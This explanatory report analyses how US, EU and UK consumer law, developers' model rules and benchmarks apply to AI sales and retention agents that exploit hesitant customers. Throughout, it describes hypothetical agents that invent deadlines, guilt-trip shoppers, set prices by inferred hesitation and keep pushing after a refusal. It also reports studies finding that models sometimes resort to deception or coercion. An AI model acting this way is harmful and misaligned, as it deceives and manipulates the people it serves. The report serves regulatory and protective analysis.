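Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) restates the test for each. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and the misleading part is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

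The pressing reply to the mattress shopper is deceptive. The shop has no plans to change the price, so "I can only hold this price until midnight" is false. A reasonable shopper could easily believe it, since some sales do end at midnight, and its purpose is to affect whether they buy tonight. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, so it wouldn't help the shop that nobody told the agent to invent a deadline.

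The question "How many more mornings like that do you want?" is harder to challenge because it makes no explicit claim. It does imply that the mattress will end the shopper's pain, and a company needs evidence for a health benefit it implies, just as it does for one it states. If the company has good evidence, the question could be challenged only under the unfairness test.

That test is hard to meet. The shopper can close the chat, and if they buy, they have 100 nights to get their $900 back, so the FTC would struggle to show a substantial injury that they couldn't avoid. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, which matters for an agent that talks to thousands. But the statement also says that emotional impact will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. It recognises that some sales techniques stop people from making their own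 decisions, but its example of undue influence is selling fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients, a much more extreme case than that of a shopper with a sore back.

Section 5 therefore works well against agents that lie to hesitant customers but poorly against agents that only pressure them. Customers also can't sue under it themselves, although many state consumer laws let them bring similar claims.

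### A few days to change one's mind

Lawmakers also address sales pressure by letting buyers undo the sale. The FTC's Cooling-Off Rule dates from the 1970s, when the agency was collecting complaints about door-to-door sellers' high-pressure tactics. It gives people three business days to cancel many purchases made at home or at temporary venues such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds.

The rule doesn't cover sales made entirely online, by post or by phone. The mattress shopper therefore has no federal right to cancel, even though they are at home while a skilled seller works on their doubts, which is close to the situation the FTC had in mind. The distinction makes some sense, because it is easier to close a browser than to get a salesperson to leave your home.

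In the EU, the shopper would have 14 days to withdraw, as with most online contracts. EU lawmakers gave online buyers this right because they can't see the goods first, and gave it to doorstep buyers because they may face surprise and psychological pressure. An AI sales agent can apply that pressure online too. In *slewo v Ledowski* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a German buyer could return a mattress even after removing its protective film.

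A major advantage of a cooling-off right is that buyers can use it without proving, or even noticing, that they were pressured. It works best for people who regret a purchase as soon as the conversation ends. It helps less when buyers still believe what the agent told them, or never get round to packing up a bulky item such as a mattress. Buyers who contact the shop to return something may also reach the same agent and be given reasons to keep it.

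### Pressure under EU law

The EU's main law on sales tactics is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Its blacklist bans certain practices in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to get an immediate decision. This covers the invented midnight deadline, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that it influenced anybody.

For tactics that aren't on the list, the directive has a test for aggressive practices, which a regulator has to work through in steps:

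1. The trader used harassment, coercion or undue influence.
2. This significantly impaired the average consumer's freedom of choice, or was likely to.
3. It led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, or was likely to.

Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Courts also consider the timing and persistence of the pressure, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

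In *Orange Polska* (2019), the Court of Justice considered a telecoms company that sent couriers to customers' homes with contracts ordered online or by phone. Customers had to sign or refuse while the courier was there. The Polish consumer authority thought this practice was aggressive. The Court held that it wasn't aggressive in itself, even if the company hadn't sent each customer all the terms beforehand. It would become aggressive if the company or the courier also pressured customers, for example by making them uncomfortable or confusing their thinking about the decision.

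One of the Court's examples was a warning that anyone who delayed signing would get worse terms later. The mattress agent tells the shopper almost exactly this, and the Court didn't limit its example to false warnings. So an agent that truthfully says the price will rise by $100 tomorrow, and repeats this each time the shopper asks for time to think, could be breaking EU law. A single calm mention is very unlikely to break it, because the Court said only that such warnings could count, and the pressure must still significantly impair the shopper's freedom of choice.

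Another example was a courier who tells the customer about possibly getting a bad evaluation if the customer doesn't sign the contract. An AI agent could easily make a similar appeal by falsely claiming to have a boss.

The shop would have a decent defence, because it isn't obvious what position of power it exploits. A shopper in a chat has no courier standing in the hall and owes the shop nothing. A regulator could reply that the shop has power because its agent knows the shopper is in pain and wavering, while the shopper can't see what the agent infers from that. The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive gives this argument some support. In one example, a trader detects that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertising to match. The Commission considers that using such knowledge can amount to undue influence. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and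 the argument is weaker for an undecided adult than for an unhappy teenager.

In *Compass Banca* (2024), an Italian lender offered personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and customers signed both contracts at once. The Italian competition authority considered this aggressive, partly because presenting the two together could lead people to believe they had to take both. The directive assumes an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, and an Italian court asked whether such a person can also be subject to cognitive biases.

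The Court of Justice answered that biases can distort the behaviour of even a reasonably careful person. But a regulator that relies on a bias described by psychologists must also show that the practice was likely to have that effect in the particular case. The court added that selling the two products together is not always aggressive.

An AI agent's deployer may already have the evidence in its own records. Suppose the mattress shop tested two versions of its agent, and the one that asked about painful mornings sold 15% more to shoppers who had asked for time to think. That would be strong evidence that the question changes decisions. The regulator would still have to show that the question impaired the shoppers' choice rather than reminding them of a good reason to buy.

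In *Compass Banca*, the Court also accepted that an authority that finds such a practice unfair may order the company to leave a reasonable interval between the two signatures, unless a less restrictive measure would work equally well. By the same reasoning, a regulator might order the mattress shop to wait until the next day before taking an order from anyone who had asked for time to think. That would protect the shopper before they pay, which a right to return the mattress doesn't do.

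The table gives the likely result for four tactics, assuming that the shopper is an ordinary adult.

| Tactic | Section 5 of the FTC Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a midnight deadline | Deceptive | Banned outright |
| Repeating a true deadline whenever the shopper hesitates | Lawful | Possibly aggressive |
| Asking how many more painful mornings they want | Lawful unless it implies a cure the shop can't support | Possibly aggressive, but hard to prove |
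| Messaging again and again after a clear no | Probably lawful | Banned if persistent and unwanted |

The directive therefore comes closer than American law to distinguishing between answering a doubt and exploiting it. But legality under the directive still depends on how hard the agent pushes and how weak the customer is, and there is no separate category for a push timed to a moment of doubt.

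### What the EU's AI Act adds

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned two kinds of manipulation since February 2025. The first is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and the second is exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Both bans apply only if the practice materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

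The vulnerabilities must come from age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Momentary hesitation is none of these. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the bans, some temporary situations can qualify, such as unemployment or heavy debt, but loneliness as such does not, because anyone can experience it. The same reasoning surely excludes hesitation over a purchase.

The shopper's back pain could matter more legally than their doubt, because a long-term back condition may be a disability. An agent that uses the pain to get a sale might then be exploiting a vulnerability listed in the law. But a refundable $900 purchase is unlikely to cause significant harm. An agent that used the same approach to sell a large loan to someone already deep in debt would be much more likely to break the law.

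The ban on manipulative techniques applies even when the buyer has none of the vulnerabilities listed in the Act, and it covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. According to the Commission's guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the way people reward it. A deployer therefore can't rely on having given the agent polite instructions. Most sales chats still fall outside the ban because of its significant-harm requirement, and under a recital to the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

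Separate rules apply to emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, including the voice. A phone agent that listens for pauses and rising pitch to judge whether a customer is about to buy is probably covered because it infers an intention, even if hesitation is not an emotion. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may therefore use it on customers who phone, but not to monitor its staff's anger.

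The EU's AI Act requires a company that uses emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. The Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) describes revised timelines under the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus. The Commission's original proposal for that law didn't change the AI Act's two bans on manipulation.

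These rules have a large gap because written text isn't biometric data. If a shopper types "I need to think about it," an agent can infer that they are wavering, and these rules don't require it to tell them. Companies may not lose much by leaving customers' voices unanalyzed. In the hesitation-detection competition described earlier, a system that used only transcripts did as well as one that also used sound and video.

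A wider duty, which applies from August 2026, is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. This is a good rule, but it doesn't help the mattress shopper much, because they already know they are talking to an AI agent but not that it has classified them as undecided.

### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would keep the directive's general rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add new ones on dark patterns, personalisation and addictive design. The act would apply directly in all 27 member states, replacing national versions of the rules. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on the proposal. As drafted, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

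Its blacklist would have 62 entries. Ten of them are dark patterns, including creating an impression of scarcity and presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, according to Dolejš in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, adds repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The last two practices would cover much of what a pushy retention agent does. "Before you do something you might regret" presents cancelling as a mistake, and a second appeal after a refusal is an attempt to reverse it. Both entries would protect the mattress shopper less clearly, because "I need to think about it" isn't yet a decision.

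The proposal also contains a general ban on designing or operating an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. Whether this ban covers a sales agent will depend largely on whether the agent's words count as part of the interface. "Operating" is a broad term, and it would be strange to ban guilt-tripping text on a button but allow it in the chat window beside it.

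The Commission would also change who counts as vulnerable. The current directive refers to people's "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposed text refers to disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues welcome this in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026) as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, is less positive about the change and heads that part of the article "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough".

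Domínguez de Olazábal argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation, because money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure, and that companies infer such weaknesses and adapt to them. An AI agent can do the same. But someone who is merely undecided isn't suffering a grave misfortune, so the new wording wouldn't cover them unless something more serious lay behind their doubt. It might cover a shopper who mentions that they haven't slept properly since a bereavement.

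The Commission had a broader option. In May 2026 the DSA Observatory (2026) published a proposal to state explicitly that exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability breaches the professional care a trader owes. The Commission's impact assessment also favoured a ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the ban is missing from the relevant article, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. A rule against exploiting vulnerabilities would have come closest to covering inferred hesitation, but it would have been hard to apply because almost every good sales reply addresses some weakness in the customer's knowledge or confidence.

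Other parts of the package would strengthen enforcement. The Commission could investigate infringements across the EU and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The proposal also treats a decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision, which would make it easier to apply the rules to companies that talk people out of leaving. Its rules on AI agents, however, concern agents that buy things for consumers.

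### Who answers for the agent in the UK

Under the CMA's guidance of 9 March 2026, a company that deploys an AI agent is responsible for what it does, just as it would be for an employee, no matter who built the agent. A company that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and might have to compensate customers. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act now allows the CMA to impose these fines without first going to court.

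In 2024, a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from a customer whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. Under the CMA's approach, a mattress shop couldn't blame the vendor for the midnight deadline either, although it might want its money back from the vendor afterwards.

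The CMA says companies should tell customers about the AI agent where this might affect their decisions, train it to follow consumer law, monitor it, and fix problems quickly. Agents should not mislead customers by what they say or leave out. Offers and price reductions must be genuine. People with suitable experience should regularly review what the agent tells customers.

The guidance's examples are all errors, namely wrong information about prices, mishandled refunds and badly labelled endorsements. It doesn't mention persuasion, pressure or hesitation. An agent that presses a hesitant shopper with true statements isn't making an error, so a reviewer who follows the examples could find nothing to correct in the conversation.

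The CMA recommends testing agents before deployment and names A/B testing as a method. A/B testing is useful for checking whether customers get correct answers, but it could also make matters worse by leading a company to choose the pushier agent.

The guidance's silence isn't permission, because UK law still bans aggressive practices, including undue influence. The CMA's longer research paper, published the same day, discusses manipulation. The law firm HSF Kramer, in its summary of both documents, warns that personalised support may "tip over into manipulation". But a company's compliance staff are most likely to read the guidance, which gives no example of where support becomes manipulation.

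### Two subscribers and two prices

The agent described earlier bases the discounts it offers to keep subscribers on how hesitant they seem. When Ana writes, "I think I want to cancel," it cuts her $30-a-month streaming plan to $25. Ben has the same plan and gets it for $15 a month after writing, "Cancel it." Because Ana sounded less certain, she pays $120 more than Ben over the next year.

The agent can reach this result without disliking polite people. Suppose the service has 100 customers like Ana and 100 like Ben, and serving one more subscriber costs almost nothing.

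| | Would stay at $25 | Would stay at $15 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 customers who sound unsure | 70 | 90 |
| 100 customers who sound firm | 10 | 40 |

The unsure customers bring in $1,750 a month at $25, compared with $1,350 at $15. The firm ones bring in $600 at $15, but only $250 at $25. Charging the unsure customers $25 and the firm ones $15 therefore earns $2,350 a month.

If the service had to charge everybody the same price, it would choose $25, because that would earn $2,000, compared with $1,950 at $15. Ana would pay what she pays now, but 30 of the customers like Ben would leave instead of staying at a price they were happy with. This is the best argument for letting the agent charge customers different prices, and it is strong in this example.

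But this depends on small differences. If 45 of the firm customers, rather than 40, would stay at $15, the service's preferred single price would be $15, which would earn $2,025. A ban on separate prices would then save Ana $10 a month at the company's expense. The FTC concludes from limited research that personalised pricing probably raises profits, helps some consumers and hurts others, and that consumers are less likely to benefit as it becomes more sophisticated.

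Truth on the Market's *Fine Print for Every Price* (2026), a critique of the FTC's proposal, argues that companies can't identify exactly what each person would pay, and that competition limits them anyway. Its example is a milk buyer who sees the price before buying and knows several other shops that sell the same milk. Ana is in a worse position because she sees only her own offer, and no other company sells her watchlist. An inaccurate estimate doesn't help her either, since she may be just as determined to leave as Ben but more polite.

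Another objection to the two prices is that customers pay more for being tactful or for writing cautiously in a second language. Once customers learned of the practice, they would all write "cancel it", and the agent could no longer use their wording to identify and help those with real doubts.

### Does the company have to tell them?

The FTC announced its proposed statement on personalised pricing on 19 August 2026, after a 2–0 vote. The FTC concedes that Congress hasn't given it the power to ban the practice in all circumstances. But where people reasonably expect a price not to depend on their personal data, the FTC says a company should clearly disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for this, and the types of data it used. Failing to do so is likely to be unfair or deceptive under section 5.

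The FTC's examples include a hotel that charges more because it believes a guest is travelling to a funeral, and a ride-hailing company that charges more because the customer doesn't have a competitor's app installed. The second example resembles Ana's case because in both, the company uses a sign that the customer probably won't go elsewhere.

The company could answer that Ana got a discount. She pays $5 less than before, whereas every example in the statement involves a higher price. The company could also argue that subscribers don't expect identical offers because they know they can haggle over a cancellation, as SiriusXM's long-term customers did for years. These arguments are reasonable, but they would be much weaker if the agent had called $25 "the best we can do". The FTC also warns that a company may deceive customers by letting them mistake a higher personalised price for a reward,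 and that calling a price "specially selected" would probably mislead them.

An honest disclosure to Ana might read, "We set this price by estimating, from your messages today, what it would take to keep you." Anyone who read that would ask for a better offer, so disclosure would do more to stop this practice than "Sponsored" labels did to protect the book buyers in Salvi's experiment.

In the mattress shop, where hesitation lowers the price, the statement would instead protect customers who pay full price. If the agent quietly sells the $900 mattress for $800 to shoppers who hesitate, those who pay $900 may reasonably believe that everyone pays it. On the FTC's reasoning, the shop has misled them.

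The FTC says that the statement isn't binding and that the agency would still have to prove a violation of an existing rule in each case. The FTC takes no position on whether fully disclosed personalised pricing can be unfair. Public comments closed on 25 September, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Personalized Pricing Raises the Stakes for Ad Practices and Consumer Privacy*. In late October, Tsoury (2026) still described the statement as a proposal in *The rules behind the retention offer*.

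In New York, a company that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" in capital letters beside the price. The state can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. The law took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed retailers' claim that it violated their freedom of speech.

The law would probably cover the $800 mattress if the agent based the discount on what the shopper wrote in a chat linked to their account. But it exempts offers to existing subscribers that are below their contract price. Ana and Ben both got such an offer, so the service wouldn't have to tell them anything. Lawmakers may have meant to exempt ordinary loyalty discounts, but the exemption also covers offers made to keep a customer from cancelling, even when the price depends on how hesitant the customer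 seems.

The notice is also less informative than the one the FTC wants. It reveals that personal data affected the price, but not which data or whether they raised or lowered it. A shopper who got $100 off for wavering would see the same words as one who paid $100 more for seeming keen. The EU's existing rule similarly requires traders to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price, but not to explain how.

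The Digital Fairness Act would go further by prohibiting personalised prices that are based on profiling and reasonably likely to cause harm, where the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out. Ana is an adult who sounded unsure, so this rule wouldn't help her either.

### Has any regulator acted?

No regulator seems to have publicly brought a case over an AI agent exploiting a customer's hesitation. Such a case could exist but be hard to recognise, because investigations can stay confidential for a long time and a settlement might describe the conduct as ordinary deception.

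The closest cases only partly match an AI agent exploiting a customer's hesitation. In 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational agents for making sales calls, but the suit concerned the company's promises to the businesses that bought them. In 2022 the CMA began investigating the online mattress company Emma Sleep over tactics that included countdown timers, but these were on web pages that every visitor could see. Regulators are also paying more attention to personalised prices. Holland & Knight (2026) describes aggressive enforcement by New Jersey, Maryland, Connecticut and New York.

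A first case would probably involve a false statement, because that is easiest to prove. If an agent said the price would rise at midnight, a regulator can read the transcript, check whether the price rose, and win without mentioning hesitation. To show that an agent exploited doubt with true statements, the regulator would have to compare what the agent told hesitant customers with what it told everyone else, which no single customer can do. HSF Kramer reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) now uses AI agents to look for breaches of consumer law, but the companies hold the conversations it would need for that comparison.

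## What rules have been proposed for agents, and can they be checked?

The law in most places forbids lying to a hesitant customer but often allows pressuring them with true statements. Some proposed rules go further. The developers of leading language models limit what a deployer can make their models do, and a digital rights group and several academics have listed tactics that chatbots should avoid. Few of these rules were written for sales agents, and all of them depend on somebody checking what agents do.

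### The model developers' rules

OpenAI publishes the rules it wants its models to follow in the Model Spec. OpenAI's own limits take priority, followed by the instructions of "developers", the companies that build products on its models (the vendor and the shop in the mattress example), and then those of users. When OpenAI released an earlier version, it said that developers and users could override most of the guidelines within its limits. A mattress shop may therefore tell its agent to recommend only the shop's mattresses, sound cheerful and try to make a sale.

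OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and does, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A sales agent that invents a midnight deadline to rush a hesitant customer violates both of these values.

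*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage that is directly relevant to inferred hesitation. In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

An estimate that a subscriber is wavering is a prediction of this kind. When the subscriber writes, "I think I want to cancel," the agent may mention the watchlist, but it must not act as though "I think" meant "I'd rather stay". A company that cited the same passage to defend "before you do something you might regret" would have a poor defence, because the phrase gives the subscriber nothing to reflect on except possible regret.

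OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is weaker on pressure that the deployer asks for. It barred the model from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and from seeking revenue or upsells for OpenAI. Neither rule covers an agenda that comes from a deployer, such as a mattress shop. The document also set a few "red lines", one of which was that OpenAI wouldn't allow targeted or large-scale manipulation with its models. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines haven't changed since. An agent that makes thousands of subscribers feel guilty arguably crosses this one, but the same red line also mentions civic participation, so OpenAI may have had more serious manipulation in mind.

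OpenAI added its new guidance on human agency as a default. The chain of command is largely unchanged, so a deployer may be able to override some of that guidance. A default that can be overridden mostly protects customers from companies that have not considered the issue.

The new Spec also covers memory. Mowshowitz summarises its advice as using what the model knows about a person without overgeneralising, and working it in silently or naturally where possible. This is pleasant when an agent remembers someone's bed size, but if it silently uses a remark about back pain to choose a sales pitch, the shopper can't tell why the agent chose that pitch, which is what Susser and colleagues object to.

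Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, set out in *Claude's Constitution*, are more explicit about pressure. The document describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and is the final authority on them. In the version released in January 2026, a deployer may restrict and adapt what Claude does, and Claude should usually follow even an odd instruction if there could be a legitimate business reason for it. But a deployer may not turn Claude against users. Whatever its instructions, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and should not manipulate them against their interests. Anthropic's examples of manipulation are false urgency, threats and exploiting emotions.

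Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows emotional appeals only if they are accurate and relevant. Anthropic also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. These rules resemble Noggle's account of manipulation and the earlier test of whether a reply would still work if the customer knew the reason for it.

The constitution's rules leave a determined deployer some room to pressure customers. They set no maximum number of save offers, and a streaming service could argue that pressing a half-price plan on a subscriber isn't manipulation "against" their interests because the plan benefits them. An agent that isn't allowed to cancel subscriptions should at least say so, so that the subscriber doesn't waste time trying to cancel through it.

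KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always match the ideals in its constitution.

A deployer can also avoid the rules by using a different model. Javo's developer took an openly available Qwen model and trained it further, so neither OpenAI's rules nor Anthropic's applied. Anthropic itself has some specialised models that don't fully fit its constitution. The vendor Simba Voice advises that one save offer is generally fine but several are not. This is more precise than the guidance from OpenAI or Anthropic, but Simba Voice's clients are free to ignore it.

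### A list of 37 dark patterns

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights non-profit, approached the problem from the customer's side. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) went through existing lists of dark patterns, kept the patterns that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. Their final list has 37 patterns in five areas: misuse of data and memory, misleading information, engagement at the expense of autonomy, false emotional connection, and coercive selling.

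They focused mainly on chatbots that people use for companionship and emotional support, but several of the patterns also fit a sales or retention agent.

| Pattern | What it means | Example from the mattress shop or streaming service |
|---|---|---|
| Pressured selling | Repeated incentives, limited-time offers and other high-pressure tactics | "I can only hold this price until midnight" |
| Confirm-shaming | Using shame or guilt to influence a decision | "Can you tell me what we did wrong?" |
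| Selective framing | Stressing some facts and leaving out others | Mentioning the watchlist but not the six weeks without watching anything |
| Manipulation through hyper-personalisation | Choosing tactics to suit one person, or repeating what worked on them before | Using guilt because it kept this subscriber last year |
| Targeting users when vulnerable | Exploiting a weak moment | Bringing up the bad back when the shopper wavers |
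| Payment to avoid negative consequences | Making people pay to keep something they already have | Threatening to delete the watchlist |

The list describes what chatbots could do without measuring how often they do it. Joshi and colleagues say they have no evidence of companies targeting users' vulnerable moments and haven't seen chatbots demand payment to avoid a loss. But they warn that a chatbot optimised for engagement may learn to draw on what users have confided in it.

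Joshi and colleagues think users may welcome some of these patterns, such as role-play, but want designers to avoid others altogether, including playing on emotions and targeting people when they are vulnerable. They also recommend that chatbots avoid emotionally charged language when promoting a purchase, upgrade or subscription renewal. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule and would stop a retention agent from saying, "We'd be so sorry to lose you!"

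Other recommendations are to let conversations end instead of prolonging them, to give users a way to report a chatbot that tries to keep them from leaving, and to label sponsored content clearly. Labels barely helped the book buyers in Salvi's experiment, so labeling alone probably wouldn't achieve much.

Designers can also undermine a good rule by the way they implement it. Joshi and colleagues describe a ChatGPT pop-up that suggested taking a break after a long session. The button for continuing was large, black and labelled "keep chatting", while the option to stop was small, plain text that read "This was helpful". A streaming service could similarly put a cancel button beside its agent's chat but make it small and plain.

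### Remedies from researchers

Two papers from a 2026 workshop on commercial incentives and ethical design propose changes to how companies build chatbots. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes designs that exploit people's impulse to build and tend relationships, so that people serve the product's interests instead of their own. Its examples come from people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations on Character.AI.

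Most of the seven patterns, such as picking fights with users or cutting them off from friends, have little to do with selling mattresses. The exception is "endlessly coaxing the user to engage", in which the chatbot praises the question, answers it, and then asks another question or offers to do something more. A sales agent that ends every reply this way never gives a polite shopper a natural moment to leave.

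Hiniker and colleagues suggest five remedies:

- Designers should never make users' attachment a goal in itself.
- Chatbots should guide people back to relationships with other people.
- Companies should never optimise a chatbot for engagement or attachment.
- They should test it regularly for manipulative behaviour, using what psychologists know about unhealthy relationships.
- They could have several chatbots serve each user, so that the user doesn't become attached to one persona.

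The third remedy matters most for sales, where it would mean no longer optimising agents for the save rate. That would remove much of the reason for an agent to learn to pressure customers. A company can't be expected to ignore its sales, but it can also consider other measures when choosing which version of an agent to keep. A modest equivalent of the second remedy is for the agent to offer a summary for both people to read when a shopper wants to ask their partner about the mattress.

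Using several chatbots would help less. Sierra's agents already use 15 or more models, but customers hear one voice. The hesitant customer's problem is also usually pressure rather than attachment.

The other workshop paper, Zinke-Wehlmann's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & Conversational Agents*, reviewed 28 studies and found that chatbots can show dark patterns even when no designer intended them. Zinke-Wehlmann concludes that making designers aware of the problem won't solve it. Only one person did the review, but the finding fits El and Zou's results from training models to write sales pitches. A rule that forbids only deliberate manipulation would miss much of what agents do.

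### What companies could object to

One objection is that words like "care", "agency" and "pressure" are too vague to follow. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint about OpenAI's new Spec, that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. This is a serious weakness for sales, where hard cases are common. An example showing whether an agent may mention a real deadline twice would be much more useful than one showing that it shouldn't invent a deadline, which is already obvious.

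Even a vague rule can be tested. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's Spec, with lower scores on some important rules, such as avoiding political manipulation. These models are old and both documents have changed, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but they show that testers can turn general principles into specific cases. A deployer could do the same by writing down 50 awkward moments from its own chats and deciding in advance which replies are acceptable.

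Companies could also object that the rules reduce their sales, and some pressure does work. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment with web pages, mild dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service, while aggressive ones provoked a backlash.

The cost of a rule depends on which customers the company would have kept without it. Suppose 700 subscribers turn down a streaming service's first offer, and a second offer would keep 50 of them at $30 a month. A limit of one offer then seems to cost the service $1,500 a month. But if 30 of the 50 would have stayed only because they were tired of arguing, $900 of that is money the rule is meant to save customers. The service can recover most of the other $600 by putting both offers in its first message. Not every rule is expensive, either. Javo's developer found that teaching the agent limits on discounts and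 claims hardly changed its sales score.

A company that stops pressuring customers may still lose business to competitors that continue. This is a better argument for applying the same rules to every company than for having no rules.

The strongest objection to broad rules is that they would also stop honest persuasion. Joshi and colleagues count limited-time offers as pressured selling without separating real deadlines from false ones. If a company took that literally, its agent couldn't tell a hesitant shopper that a sale really does end tonight. A ban on emotional language could also stop an agent from being kind to someone who is nervous about spending $900. Anthropic's rule handles these cases better because it permits an appeal that is accurate and relevant. But it is harder to check, because someone has to judge relevance in every case, whereas a filter can detect deadline words such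 as "midnight".

### What existing tests measure

The best-known test for manipulative chatbots is DarkBench, which Kran and colleagues published in 2025. It has 660 prompts, each meant to give a model an opportunity to misbehave in one of six ways:

- favouring certain products or brands
- encouraging users to keep coming back
- agreeing with users too readily, known as sycophancy
- claiming human feelings or experiences
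- producing harmful content
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text when asked only to edit it.

DarkBench uses a second language model to decide whether each reply from the model being tested shows a dark pattern. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports that DarkBench found dark patterns in roughly half of the conversations with 14 models. Those models came out in 2024 or earlier, so the figure may not apply to current ones.

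DarkBench is also a poor guide to how an agent treats a hesitant shopper, because it has no category for false urgency or for persisting after a refusal. Its "user retention" category covers chatbots that pose as the user's friend, not attempts to keep a subscriber, so an agent could get a perfect score and still repeatedly offer discounts to a customer who is trying to leave.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that DarkBench lacks a formal definition of a dark pattern. They add that because DarkBench uses one model to judge another, it can't show whether people notice the tactics or how they interpret them.

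Newer tests improve on single prompts by using longer conversations. Shi and colleagues describe PersuSafety, which checks whether a model refuses unethical requests to persuade someone and whether it avoids manipulative tactics over several turns. In these tests, models sometimes resorted to coercion or deception. ImpactBench simulates adversarial conversations and is meant to measure what happens to the person as well as what the chatbot writes. But testing whether a chatbot manipulates people doesn't show whether it does so more when they hesitate.

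### Can customers spot it themselves?

Companies and regulators would have less need for tests if customers reliably noticed pressure. Shi and colleagues showed 34 people eleven scenarios, each with two chatbot replies, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral. Participants said which reply they preferred, whether they saw anything manipulative, how it made them feel and who was responsible.

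They readily noticed when a chatbot broke strong social norms, such as by pretending to have authority, and were alert to commercial bias, intrusive questions and overconfidence. But they often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or took them for ordinary help, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement, both of which are true of a shopper comparing mattresses.

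Most participants resisted what they saw as deceptive, but a smaller group noticed the tactics and still accepted or even preferred some manipulative replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. This would give companies only weak evidence that such rules are paternalistic, because the participants were judging written scenarios and had nothing to lose by preferring the warmer reply.

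The participants also disagreed about who was to blame. Some held companies and developers responsible, some the model and some the user, and many thought responsibility was shared or unclear.

People missed the subtler tactics even when they saw both replies side by side. A real customer sees only one reply, so the study probably overstates how much customers notice.

Software could detect dark patterns for customers. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog, a browser tool that monitors a user's conversation with a chatbot. A separate language model checks each reply for five of DarkBench's six patterns, excluding user retention, and a cartoon dog warns the user when the model finds one.

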